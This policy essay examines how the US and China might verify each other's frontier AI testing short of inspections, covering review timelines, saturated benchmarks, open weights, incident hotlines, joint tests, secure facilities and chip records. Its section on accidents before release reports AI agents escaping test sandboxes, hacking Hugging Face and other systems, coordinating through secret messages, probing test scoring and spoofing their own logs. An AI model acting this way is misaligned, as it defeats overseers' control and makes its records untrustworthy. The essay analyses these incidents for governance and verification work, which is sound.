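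The same testers would also have had to examine other companies' models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so they would have had a fourth review to do in late August. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists seven new models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI between 9 and 18 November, and 30-day reviews of all seven would have overlapped from 19 October to 8 November. Two of the seven, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model with different safeguards, which would have saved some work.

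A government can handle overlapping reviews by hiring more testers, but the American centre has had trouble keeping even a director. According to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), one director served only days in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months.

Companies also have a commercial reason not to wait. Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the lead and held it for a median of about seven weeks. Epoch counts any higher score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error, so the real turnover is somewhat slower. Still, a 30-day review would take up about three fifths of a typical leader's time at the top if its rivals did not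 also have to wait.

### What changes after the test

A product can gain new tools within two weeks of its release. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. On 20 November, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*, it began letting Claude see business customers' screens and work in their desktop programs. Four days later, it let Claude exchange files with connected apps and let users install Claude-written programs as ordinary applications. Customers who want the newest version of Claude's desktop program now get an update about once a day.

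Each addition lets the same weights act on more of a user's computer, though none of them looks alarming and Anthropic may have tested them all carefully. A government review that ended on 8 November would have covered these tools only if the company had already built them and given them to the reviewers.

Safeguards change too. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 blocks about 55 percent fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5.1, according to TecAdmin. That is an improvement if the filters still stop everything they should, which testers would have to check again after each adjustment. A company can also give more customers access to a restricted version, such as Mythos 5.2, without changing the model.

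People discover some of a model's abilities only after working with it for a long time. Suppose testers would need 60 days on average to find a particular hidden ability, with the same chance of finding it each day. They would find it about 39 percent of the time in a 30-day review (1 − e^(−30/60)) and about 78 percent of the time in a 90-day review. Tripling the length of the review would double the chance of success, but testers would still miss the ability more than one time in five, leaving it for users to discover.

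### Tests that models outgrow

In July 2025 Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 mathematics problems hard enough to occupy researchers. The best model at the time solved about 5 percent of them. About 14 months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the last problem no AI had solved. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that Epoch had declared the tier saturated. A test is saturated when scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish between strong models.

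No agreement is likely to limit mathematical ability, and tests of dangerous skills may last longer. But suppose two governments had chosen a limit of 50 percent on a test like this one in July 2025. The limit would have seemed remote, but within 14 months at least one model would have been far past it. The test could then still show that a model had crossed the limit but not by how much, so the governments would need a harder test to decide how worried to be. Writing one in a hurry would risk errors. Mathematicians prepared the FrontierMath problems with some care, yet Epoch's June 2026 revision dealt with errors in 42 percent of them.

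METR has a similar problem with long tasks. It considers measurements of time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, and when it tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, it reported a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours. Harder tasks take longer to prepare because a task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. To establish that a task takes 160 hours, testers have to pay somebody to spend a month on it or rely on an estimate.

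Tests built on long tasks also take a long time to run. MirrorCode, a test that Epoch built with METR, asks a model to recreate real programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), models work on it by themselves for weeks at a time, and the best had scored 56 percent by July. Testers can start many three-week runs on the first day of a 30-day review, but if they discover a wrong setting when the runs end, they don't have time to repeat them before the release.

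Testers then have to work out what the model did. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies tests of AI agents, told the Associated Press that older methods looked only at the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. A tester who doesn't examine every step may miss a huge mistake. If an agent has worked for three weeks, there are many steps to examine.

### Accidents before release

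In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of several models on its own computers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of the company's research systems and of the model-sharing website Hugging Face.

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another American non-profit, to investigate. Three of their researchers worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary on the Italian site noze, reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had intended to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that 700 of them took part in the attack. They seem to have been trying to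 find out how the test's scoring worked.

According to CyberScoop, OpenAI traced the behaviour behind the Hugging Face breach to its research environment in May, more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and that the agents also got into other outside systems. OpenAI disclosed its models' role on 21 July, and state attorneys general have since opened investigations into the company.

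A government review before release would probably not have prevented any of this. The model mainly responsible was for internal research, so it had no release date from which to count back 30 days. Even if OpenAI had planned to release it in mid-August, the review would have begun in mid-July, after the attack.

The accident also happened during a test, in which OpenAI was running the models with reduced safeguards, as testers often do. A treaty requiring more tests of hacking ability would therefore create more opportunities for such accidents, unless it also set standards for the computers used for testing.

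Anadolu Agency reports that on 30 July Anthropic disclosed similar incidents, some from as early as April. Three of its models had broken into three real organisations during wrongly configured tests, and a malicious program that one of them had published ran on 15 computers. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) mentions a fourth incident, which the company had revealed by September. METR has collected dozens more from all the major AI companies. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations.

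Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation for Redwood, says that the agents tried to tamper with logs. According to noze, 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. This may be the most troubling detail for verification, because if a model can falsify the logs of its own test, a government could hand over the complete records in good faith and still give its rival a false account.

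### Weights that nobody can recall

According to TecAdmin, OpenAI plans to shut off developers' access to GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, 16 months after releasing it. OpenAI can do this because GPT-5 runs only on computers that it or its partners control. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, a smaller model whose weights it published two days before GPT-5, because other people have copies.

A mistake in testing is therefore more serious when the weights are open. In the earlier example, a 30-day review missed a hidden ability 61 percent of the time. If users later discover that ability in an open-weight model, defenders can only repair whatever the model can attack.

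Closed models also give defenders only a short warning before open-weight models catch up. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that open-weight models have trailed closed ones on the Epoch index by an average of four months since January 2026, up from three in a study the previous October.

All this is a reason to test open-weight models longest, but governments seem to do the opposite. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, reports in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that the American framework exempts Chinese open-weight models. China's filing rules do not clearly cover the publication of weights. Not every Chinese developer publishes its weights, however. Alibaba released Qwen4-Max on 16 November without them, so it could still withdraw that model.

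### Testing earlier, and testing again

The Hugging Face incident is a reason to test models before they are finished. A developer could run a quick automatic check every week during training, and the full government test could begin when the score passed a trigger. The trigger has to be lower than the agreed limit, because the model may keep improving while the testers work. Suppose the limit is a time horizon of 16 hours, and horizons double every four months, as several recent estimates suggest. The horizon then grows by a factor of 2^(1/4), or about 1.19, each month, so a one-month test should start at about 13.5 hours and a three-month test at about 9.5 hours. These figures come from the average trend across many models, but a single training run may jump much further, so a cautious negotiator would set the trigger lower still.

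An early trigger for testing improves safety but is harder for a rival government to verify. Release dates are public, so the rival can compare them with the dates of declared tests. It can't see when a training run reached a certain score or when a company's own staff began using a model. If a government tested earlier to cover internal use, its rival would have to take more on trust.

Evaluators who stay inside a company could follow its models throughout development. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The Associated Press points out that the companies can still limit these evaluators' access or stop using them.

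Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to study only the events from 7 to 13 July. The investigators had some independence: they say that OpenAI made no undisclosed redactions that mattered to their conclusions, and according to noze they worked without payment. But the behaviour had begun in May, so the inquiry mostly excluded the earlier weeks. An evaluator based permanently at OpenAI might have noticed something in May, though OpenAI's own staff had the same opportunity and missed it.

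After release, a company could repeat the quick check whenever it changed the model, its tools or its filters, and call for a full test if the score moved. The check would need a very low false alarm rate. If a product changed every day and the check gave a false alarm 1 percent of the time, testers would start three or four unnecessary full tests a year. At 5 percent they would start about 18, more than one team could finish in a year if each test took 30 days. Negotiators might prefer to exempt small changes and require full tests on fixed dates, perhaps twice a year, to catch the combined effect of those changes.

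American states are moving towards this kind of continuing oversight faster than the federal government. From 1 January 2027, New York will require the largest developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The state has also opened its own evaluation centre with $55 million in donations and capital, more than five times the federal centre's yearly budget. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that California published proposals on 18 November that include ongoing duties for developers. None of these measures requires a company to have a changed model retested, but an incident report can reveal that an earlier test missed something.

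### What waiting would cost

Opponents of longer reviews argue that a country that waits will lose its lead. This argument shaped the American order. The White House called off a signing ceremony on 21 May over fears for the country's competitiveness, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, and then cut the review from 90 days to 30. Treasury Secretary Bessent said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress replies that he assumes China will refuse to cooperate, so a Chinese offer to also wait could change the conclusion.

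Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. If American companies waited 30 days before each release and Chinese companies did not, the average gap between released models would shrink to about six months. A 90-day wait would shrink it to about four months, and would have left a lead of only a month when the gap was smallest.

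But the loss would not grow with every review. A company can train its next model while officials examine the current one, so the tenth review would shorten its lead no more than the first did. A delay before public release need not stop the company or its government from using the model. The company mainly loses sales, which matter a good deal to a developer like Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic unveils new Fable, Mythos models as competition heats up* connects the November releases with Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public. In TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026), a security executive says smaller developers might suffer more because they have fewer people to spare for a review.

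The objection is much stronger against testing before internal use. Companies increasingly use their models to help develop the next ones, so keeping a new model from a company's own researchers for a month could slow all later development. Testing before internal use is therefore the remedy most likely to make a country lose its lead, although it might have caught the Hugging Face agents in time.

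Companies paused some of their training, testing and releases in 2026, which suggests that they can survive some delay. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic suspended outside tests of hacking ability and, for several weeks, the riskier parts of its training. In late September, after an agent in training had got round its internet restrictions, OpenAI said it would pause most other work in which its most capable models had access to tools. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its instructions in internal tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Reuters. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out seven weeks after that report. In China, Z.ai withheld the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks.

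The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI cited their companies' pauses on 30 November when they called for stricter rules (Grande, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*). More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had already signed a letter asking the US government to support international efforts to slow the automation of AI development.

These pauses are weaker evidence for routine reviews than they look. The American ones followed embarrassing accidents, which gave the companies their own reasons to be careful. OpenAI and Anthropic were also in difficulty during the same months, so neither lost much ground to the other. Each company decided for itself when it was safe to resume. A Chinese official could see that OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but could not see whether the company's own researchers had stopped using it.

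## What could strengthen such an agreement short of inspections?

A government that relies on its rival's national tests cannot be sure that the tests were good, that the reports are true, or that it knows about every model. The table lists seven measures that could reduce some of these doubts without admitting inspectors, ordered from least to most intrusive. The last two come close to inspection because they depend on equipment that the rival has examined or on records from inside the other country.

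| Measure | What the other side gets | Doubt it can reduce | Tried so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notices and a hotline | Word of an accident and its likely cause | Whether an intrusion by an AI system was deliberate | US and China agreed on a channel in September 2026; no known use |
| Declarations in a standard form | Dates, scope, threshold and result of each test | What "passed" means | Not between states, for AI |
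| Shared test methods | Test designs and software | Whether the other side's testers are competent | Among allies |
| Separate tests of one open model | Two sets of scores to compare | Whether both sides' tests measure the same thing | Among allies |
| Joint tests of released models | A view of the other side's testers at work | Whether they try hard enough | US and Britain |
| A secure test facility | A score, but no weights or questions | Whether a reported score is true | Small technical trials |
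| Data-centre and chip records | An account of how computers were used | Whether hidden models exist | Research designs |

### Incident notices and a hotline

The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September is mainly meant to keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University have proposed rules for such cases. If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, the targeted government might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had ordered the interference, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Jiang wants a dedicated military line for AI incidents.

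The two governments have not said publicly what would justify a call. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would produce many more calls than Chan's. The United States has had trouble setting this kind of threshold even for domestic reporting. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says there is still no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident.

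A government also can't pass on what its companies haven't told it. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* ("What an AI safety channel should include"), argue that leading companies in both countries don't currently supply the information a hotline would need. No American federal law specifically requires them to report AI safety incidents, and the Super Intelligence Force named no penalties when it demanded reporting in October. Chinese officials have more power over companies, but Lee and Hedlin say that several agencies share the oversight and none specialises in AI safety. Companies can also be slow to learn of incidents. OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the Hugging Face attack about a week after it happened, so an American official on a hotline that week might have had nothing useful to say.

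The two countries already have a leaders' hotline and a Defense Telephone Link. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* finds both lacking in speed, expertise, protocols and resilience. An officer who answers the defence line at night may not know what model weights are or why their theft matters. Calls also sometimes go unanswered. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

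Some proposals rely less on a hotline and more on regular meetings. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue for "a habit of talking" before one is needed. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* would adapt the format of the two navies' existing talks on maritime safety, with technical subgroups and a review after each incident. The reviews would matter because a government could use the hotline to call a deliberate attack an accident. During a review, engineers could ask for logs, though an AI agent may have falsified them.

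Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, argues for comparing AI risk to disease. Under the International Health Regulations, a government must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak may be an international emergency. Governments have sometimes delayed because reporting an outbreak can reduce trade and tourism. An AI company would similarly worry about losing customers, and its government would worry about revealing how capable the model was.

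### Declarations in a standard form

A standard form would make reports of national tests easier to compare. It could ask for the model's name, a hash of the weights, the dates of the test, the subjects covered, the tools and computing time the model had, the number of attempts, the rule for marking cheating, the threshold and the result. The form would not prove that the entries were true, but if one government left the number of attempts blank, the other would at least know to ask about it.

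Companies' own publications show why a form is necessary. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims in 16 public documents from 12 AI developers and found that a reader could verify only 21 percent of them from the information released with them. Only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported any safety results alongside a release in the past year, according to research by Concordia AI cited in The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026).

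The threshold is the most sensitive entry, at least for the United States, which classifies its threshold for hacking. As with secret test questions, it could send a hash of the document that defines the threshold and release the document years later, but this is slow and rather weak reassurance. The yearly declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention also suggest that governments need a regular meeting where someone asks about what they declared, since forms that nobody checks do little good.

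### Shared test methods

Sharing testing methods helps when one government fears that the other's testers are incompetent. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) says that methods of testing for dangerous new abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading a human operator's control, are among the most valuable things the two countries could exchange. Each could learn from the other, because American researchers have more experience with such tests, while China has four years' practice in registering and testing models for regulation.

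The United States set a Cold War precedent in the early 1960s when it gave the Soviet Union the basic design of Permissive Action Links, locks that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both countries gained from preventing accidents, and that the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing much about the weapons.

AI tests are harder to separate from the abilities they measure. Testers once found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and developers then used the same idea to improve their products. Bucknall and colleagues also warn that a good test of a dangerous ability gives anyone trying to build that ability a way to measure progress. They therefore consider written protocols and research on verification safer to share than evaluations. Sheehan would weigh how much each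 method improves safety against how much it improves capability. If a method made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to have it.

The two governments would have some common ground to start from. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 American and Chinese documents, including laws, company papers and reports on new models, and found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk except privacy. The documents were collected in April 2024, before Trump replaced Biden's policies, and two countries can agree that a system should be reliable without agreeing on how to test it. Still, ITIF's *China US can compete and cooperate on AI* (2025) argues that the two countries don't need the same laws to cooperate on the technical side of safety.

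### Testing the same open model

Two institutes can check whether their tests agree by downloading the same open-weight model and testing it separately. Neither has to show the other a secret model, and both can hash the file to confirm that they have the same one. The United States and the Soviet Union once did something similar with nuclear explosions.

#### The Joint Verification Experiment

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Each side estimated the size of the other's explosions from the shock that reached its own seismometers. But the ground under the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk is old, cold and hard, and transmits a shock much better than the ground under Nevada. A 150-kiloton explosion registers at about magnitude 5.7 in Nevada and 6.1 at Semipalatinsk. An analyst who used the Nevada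 relationship between magnitude and size for a Soviet test would estimate the explosion at roughly three times its real size.

American analysts knew they needed a correction but disagreed about its size. In the 1980s the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit, and the Senate had still not approved the treaty. Weapons scientists from both countries met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, the two sides decided to settle the matter by each setting off one explosion at its own site, where both would measure it.

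The American team preferred a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lowered a cable into a hole drilled near the bomb. When the bomb went off, the shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and instruments at the surface recorded how quickly it shortened. A bigger explosion drives the shock wave faster, so the scientists could calculate the explosion's size without needing to know how well the surrounding region carries seismic waves.

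This took a lot of equipment and trust. The US Air Force flew drilling pipe and 130,000 pounds of CORRTEX gear to the Soviet Union, as the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *JVE at Nevada Test Site* shows in photographs. In the weeks before the experiment, 34 American technicians were working at the Soviet site, and Soviet scientists had been in Nevada for several other American tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Two Nuclear Devices Exploded at Once*. A cable so close to a bomb could also pick up signals that revealed something about the bomb's design, so the two sides worked out devices to block those signals.

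The Nevada explosion took place on 17 August 1988. The White House said that day that its purpose was to make it easier to agree on verification measures for the treaty (Reagan Library, 1988). The Soviet explosion followed on 14 September. The White House then said the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and unintrusive, and that Moscow should now accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988), but Moscow preferred seismometers. Independent seismologists also estimated the size of the Soviet explosion from distant stations, and came close to the on-site figure once they had corrected for the geology. The protocol the two governments signed in 1990 allowed both methods, and the treaty took effect that December, sixteen years after it was signed.

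The experiment showed how far each side could trust its instruments, which had been the main technical obstacle, but not whether any earlier Soviet test had broken the limit. Tests of a shared AI model would serve the same purpose. Unlike the size of an explosion, however, an AI model's score depends on how hard the testers try to measure it. A government could therefore test the shared model thoroughly for the exercise and its own models carelessly at home.

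#### The AI institutes' joint tests

Allied governments have already found that apparently minor choices in setting up a test can change the score. The finding came from the first pilot of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which they founded in November 2024. Its members included the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and the European Union, but not China. In the pilot, American, British and Singaporean staff tested one open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. Bucknall and colleagues note that the network used two members' software, Inspect from Britain and Moonshot from Singapore.

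Later rounds examined such choices more closely. In one, nine members and partners put thousands of translated requests to two models in ten languages and found that safeguards often worked less well outside English. They also compared an AI model's marks for the answers with human reviewers' marks, which sometimes differed. Another round, published in July 2025, covered agents that could leak private information, commit fraud or hack. Its organisers focused on test methods rather than which model did best, because settings such as the number of attempts could change the results.

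The joint American and British test of OpenAI's o1 gives a plainer example of disagreement. The American institute found o1 clearly better at hacking than the best older model in its comparison. The British institute used a different mix of exercises, some of them private, and found o1 about level with the best older model in its own comparison. The two institutes are close partners with no reason to deceive each other, so if American and Chinese testers got different results, they should suspect their methods before suspecting deception.

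Chance alone can produce a large difference. Suppose a model truly succeeds at a task 20 percent of the time, and each country runs it 50 times. The standard error of the difference between their results is

√(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 50) = 0.08,

or 8 percentage points, so the two results could easily differ by up to about 16 points. With 500 runs each, the expected range shrinks to about 5 points. The governments would have to agree in advance on the number of runs, or else they might accuse each other over noise.

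Such an exercise needs very little diplomacy. CAISI has published its scores for the Chinese model GLM-5.2, including some on public tests that a Chinese institute could repeat this month without asking anyone. The institute might still hold back its best methods, for the reasons Bucknall and colleagues give, so good results would show only the minimum its testers can do.

### Joint tests of released models

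In a joint test, people from both countries would work on the same model together. Each country could see how long the other's testers kept trying after a failure, which a table of scores doesn't show. It would also see the other's prompts and tools. Bucknall and colleagues add that testers may get privileged access to each other's software and models, which gives a hostile participant a chance to tamper with them.

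The two governments could limit this exposure by avoiding dangerous subjects. Bucknall and colleagues suggest testing models' tendency to produce false or biased content, which involves little secret knowledge. But the safest subjects to test together are also the least useful to an agreement on dangerous abilities. How to contain a model during a test might be a better subject, and both governments have already published advice on it.

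Commercial rivals have found joint testing difficult even within one country. OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on some of each other's public models in 2025. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the two companies nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. Since neither company serves mainland China, a first exercise with Chinese testers would probably have to use one open-weight model from each country, much as the nuclear experiment used one explosion at each site. The American model would then be well behind the best American models, while the Chinese model might be one of China's strongest.

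### A secure test facility

Unlike the measures discussed so far, a secure facility could let a rival check unreleased models, at least those that their owner chose to submit. An article in Lawfare sets out the principle, which is that one party runs an agreed program on its private data and shows the other only the result, with proof that the right program ran on the right data.

In one possible test, Country A encrypts a model's weights, Country B encrypts its questions, and each sends its file to computers that engineers from both countries have examined. The engineers have also read the test program, and the computers use hashes to show that they are running only that program. The computers then decrypt both files, put the questions to the model, mark the answers, release a score and erase everything else. Harack and colleagues propose a "mutually verified data center" for such work and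 consider neutral ground as a possible location.

A score between 0 and 50 reveals less than 6 bits of information, because it can take only 51 values. A one-terabyte model contains 8 trillion bits, so Country B could not reconstruct it from the scores of any plausible number of test sessions. Full transcripts would reveal much more, because Country B could train a model on the answers and Country A could read the questions. But if the machines release only a score, neither country can check for the kinds of set-up mistakes that testers have made elsewhere.

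The gain in confidence could be large. In the earlier example, a rival began with a 20 percent suspicion of a violation, and a pass reported by the other government barely changed it. If the facility's tests caught 90 percent of violations in submitted models, with the same 2 percent rate of false alarms, a pass would lower the suspicion to about 2.5 percent (0.02 / 0.804). But if Country A kept a forbidden model at home and submitted only a harmless one, that model would pass as often as an honest government's, and the suspicion would stay at 20 percent.

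The facility also needs computers that neither side can subvert. Some recent Nvidia chips offer confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while a program works on it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers this usable today for low-sensitivity computations at a limited scale, but says highly sensitive ones would require serious investment in security. In 2025 academic researchers extracted secret keys from processors with similar protections, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. They needed physical access to the machines, which the facility's host would always have.

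Secret questions raise what Harack and colleagues call the "Who watches the watchers?" problem. If Country A can't see the questions, it has to trust that they test the model's hacking ability and don't, for example, try to extract private information from its training data. Country B has a problem too, because good testers adjust their approach after reading a model's answers, and nobody outside the sealed facility can read them. The two countries might let an agreed AI agent do this work inside, but they would then need to trust the agent. Bucknall and colleagues cite early trials that kept test data private, but no pair of rival states has used such a facility for frontier models.

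### Records from data centres and chips

Hidden models are easier to detect through the computers needed to train them. A government could declare its large data centres, the number of AI chips in each, and how much computing each company used for training. Satellites can roughly check the declared data centres, but a rival would want hard-to-forge records of the chip counts and computing use.

A simple account shows what such records could rule out. Take a site with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second and running at 40 percent of that rate. In 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds) the site performs

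100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 10^26 operations.

If trustworthy records account for 95 percent of this, about 5 × 10^24 operations remain unaccounted for, half of the EU's threshold for a model with systemic risk. A developer could reach the threshold by using that share for two months, so the governments would have to add up the gaps over time. They would also have to know about every site. Harack and colleagues assume that companies will be able to train large models across many small data centres, and that better algorithms may rapidly reduce the computing needed for a given ability. Either development would make the same gap in the records more dangerous.

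*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Chinese and Western scholars, considers how the two countries might make such claims checkable. It discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and treats the three as complementary. It also stresses that the methods differ in maturity, and that finding arrangements both governments would accept will take further research and testing.

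Oversight relies on people with access to AI developers, such as auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines their task as rigorous third-party checking of developers' safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access. China and the United States each have parts of this. Chinese regulators may examine the training data and algorithms behind a public service, but The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* points out that Chinese rules give no independent evaluator a continuing place inside a laboratory. American companies have voluntarily promised evaluators such a place. Either country would still ask who appointed the other's auditors.

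Zero-knowledge proofs would reduce the need to trust a person. They let a computer show that a calculation followed the declared procedure without revealing the data it used. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, want developers to be able to prove how much computing a training run consumed, what type of training it was and whether filters removed certain data. They argue that companies will accept this only if it adds less than 10 percent to the work of training. Earlier proof systems handled models of up to about 13 billion weights and mostly covered running a model or lightly adjusting it. Even a perfect proof would cover only the training run that the developer chose to prove.

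Infrastructure-based designs use hardware to collect the evidence. A chip might sign a record of what it did, or a separate device might watch the traffic between chips. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* favours devices that tap the network, because they remove the need for chips that both countries trust. Such trust is hard to establish. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in chips made for the Chinese market, which the company denied. Harack and colleagues nonetheless rely partly on purpose-built hardware, combined with the mutually verified data centre, in their hopes for verifying rules on data-centre computing. If the rival's engineers had to visit the devices regularly, the agreement would still involve inspections.

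### How much should the two governments attempt?

Sheehan thinks that exchanging information is enough for now. Under what he calls "AI safety in parallel", each country reduces the risks because its own security requires it, whatever the other does, and the two meet to share information about threats and testing practices. He treats a binding agreement as a bonus. He says American officials could not simply believe a Chinese claim to take a danger seriously, but after enough technical conversation they could usually tell whether their counterparts had thought about it. A government that knows nothing about the other's precautions will tend to assume there are none and speed up its own AI development.

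The obvious objection is that a well-informed official can still lie or be overruled. American officials could learn how well China's testers understand hacking and still not know what the Chinese armed forces have built. Sheehan acknowledges that his approach may not be enough. The best argument for it is that most of its benefits do not depend on honesty. If an exchange teaches Chinese engineers to contain an agent during a test, Americans are safer even if Chinese officials are lying.

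Advocates of slowing AI development ask for much more. A company that delays a training run because it expects its rival to do the same needs to know that the rival has done so. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, from a group that builds verification tools, argues that technical verification would let both countries pace development without naively trusting each other. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain development in ways that others can verify and independently audit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposal, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), would restrict the scale of training through a coalition led by the United States and China and track AI chips to verify compliance.

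These advocates are right that conversation is not enough for limits on training, because cheating could bring large gains and outsiders would see little of it. But the tools they need do not yet exist at the required scale, whereas the nuclear scientists of 1987 had CORRTEX, which already worked. A government that signed in the hope of having the tools later would be relying on trust in the meantime. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends using the dialogue to prepare verification measures now, so that leaders have the option if they later want it.

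Sceptics in Washington worry about giving away capabilities. Their worry is most justified for pathogen tests, because a good question can teach a weapons maker something, and none of the measures above fully solves that problem. It is less convincing for general facts about testing and development. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that leading companies in both countries probably know most industry-level technical measures already, so publishing them would hardly change the balance.

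They also fear a bad bargain. The Heritage Foundation (2026) wanted to judge the September summit by whether it strengthened American leverage and avoided strategic concessions, rather than by the number of agreements. Sheehan also thinks the United States should refuse if China offers safety measures only in return for looser chip controls, because a government that acts half-heartedly won't make its models safe. But keeping chips out of the talks becomes much harder if the two sides want records from data centres. Washington would learn from an honest Chinese inventory which restricted chips had reached China and how many chips China could make itself, and Beijing would be very unlikely to share that information without getting something in return.

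Beijing fears an agreement that would constrain only China. Before the summit, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technology, according to The Korea Times. In July Xi called for human control of AI while opposing "overstretching the national security concept". China is behind by most estimates, so a limit on further training might lock in American companies' lead. Americans, in turn, worry that their companies and courts would uphold an agreement that China could secretly break.

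Matching obligations would address part of this, with one model from each country in every joint test and the same form for every declaration. But they can't make the two countries equally easy to observe or change the fact that one is ahead. That leaves the most room for measures that require the country behind to give up nothing and the country ahead to give up very little. VOA reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told a panel that September's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear. Even so, testing the same published model and comparing the scores would require less of the two governments than the incident channel they have already accepted.
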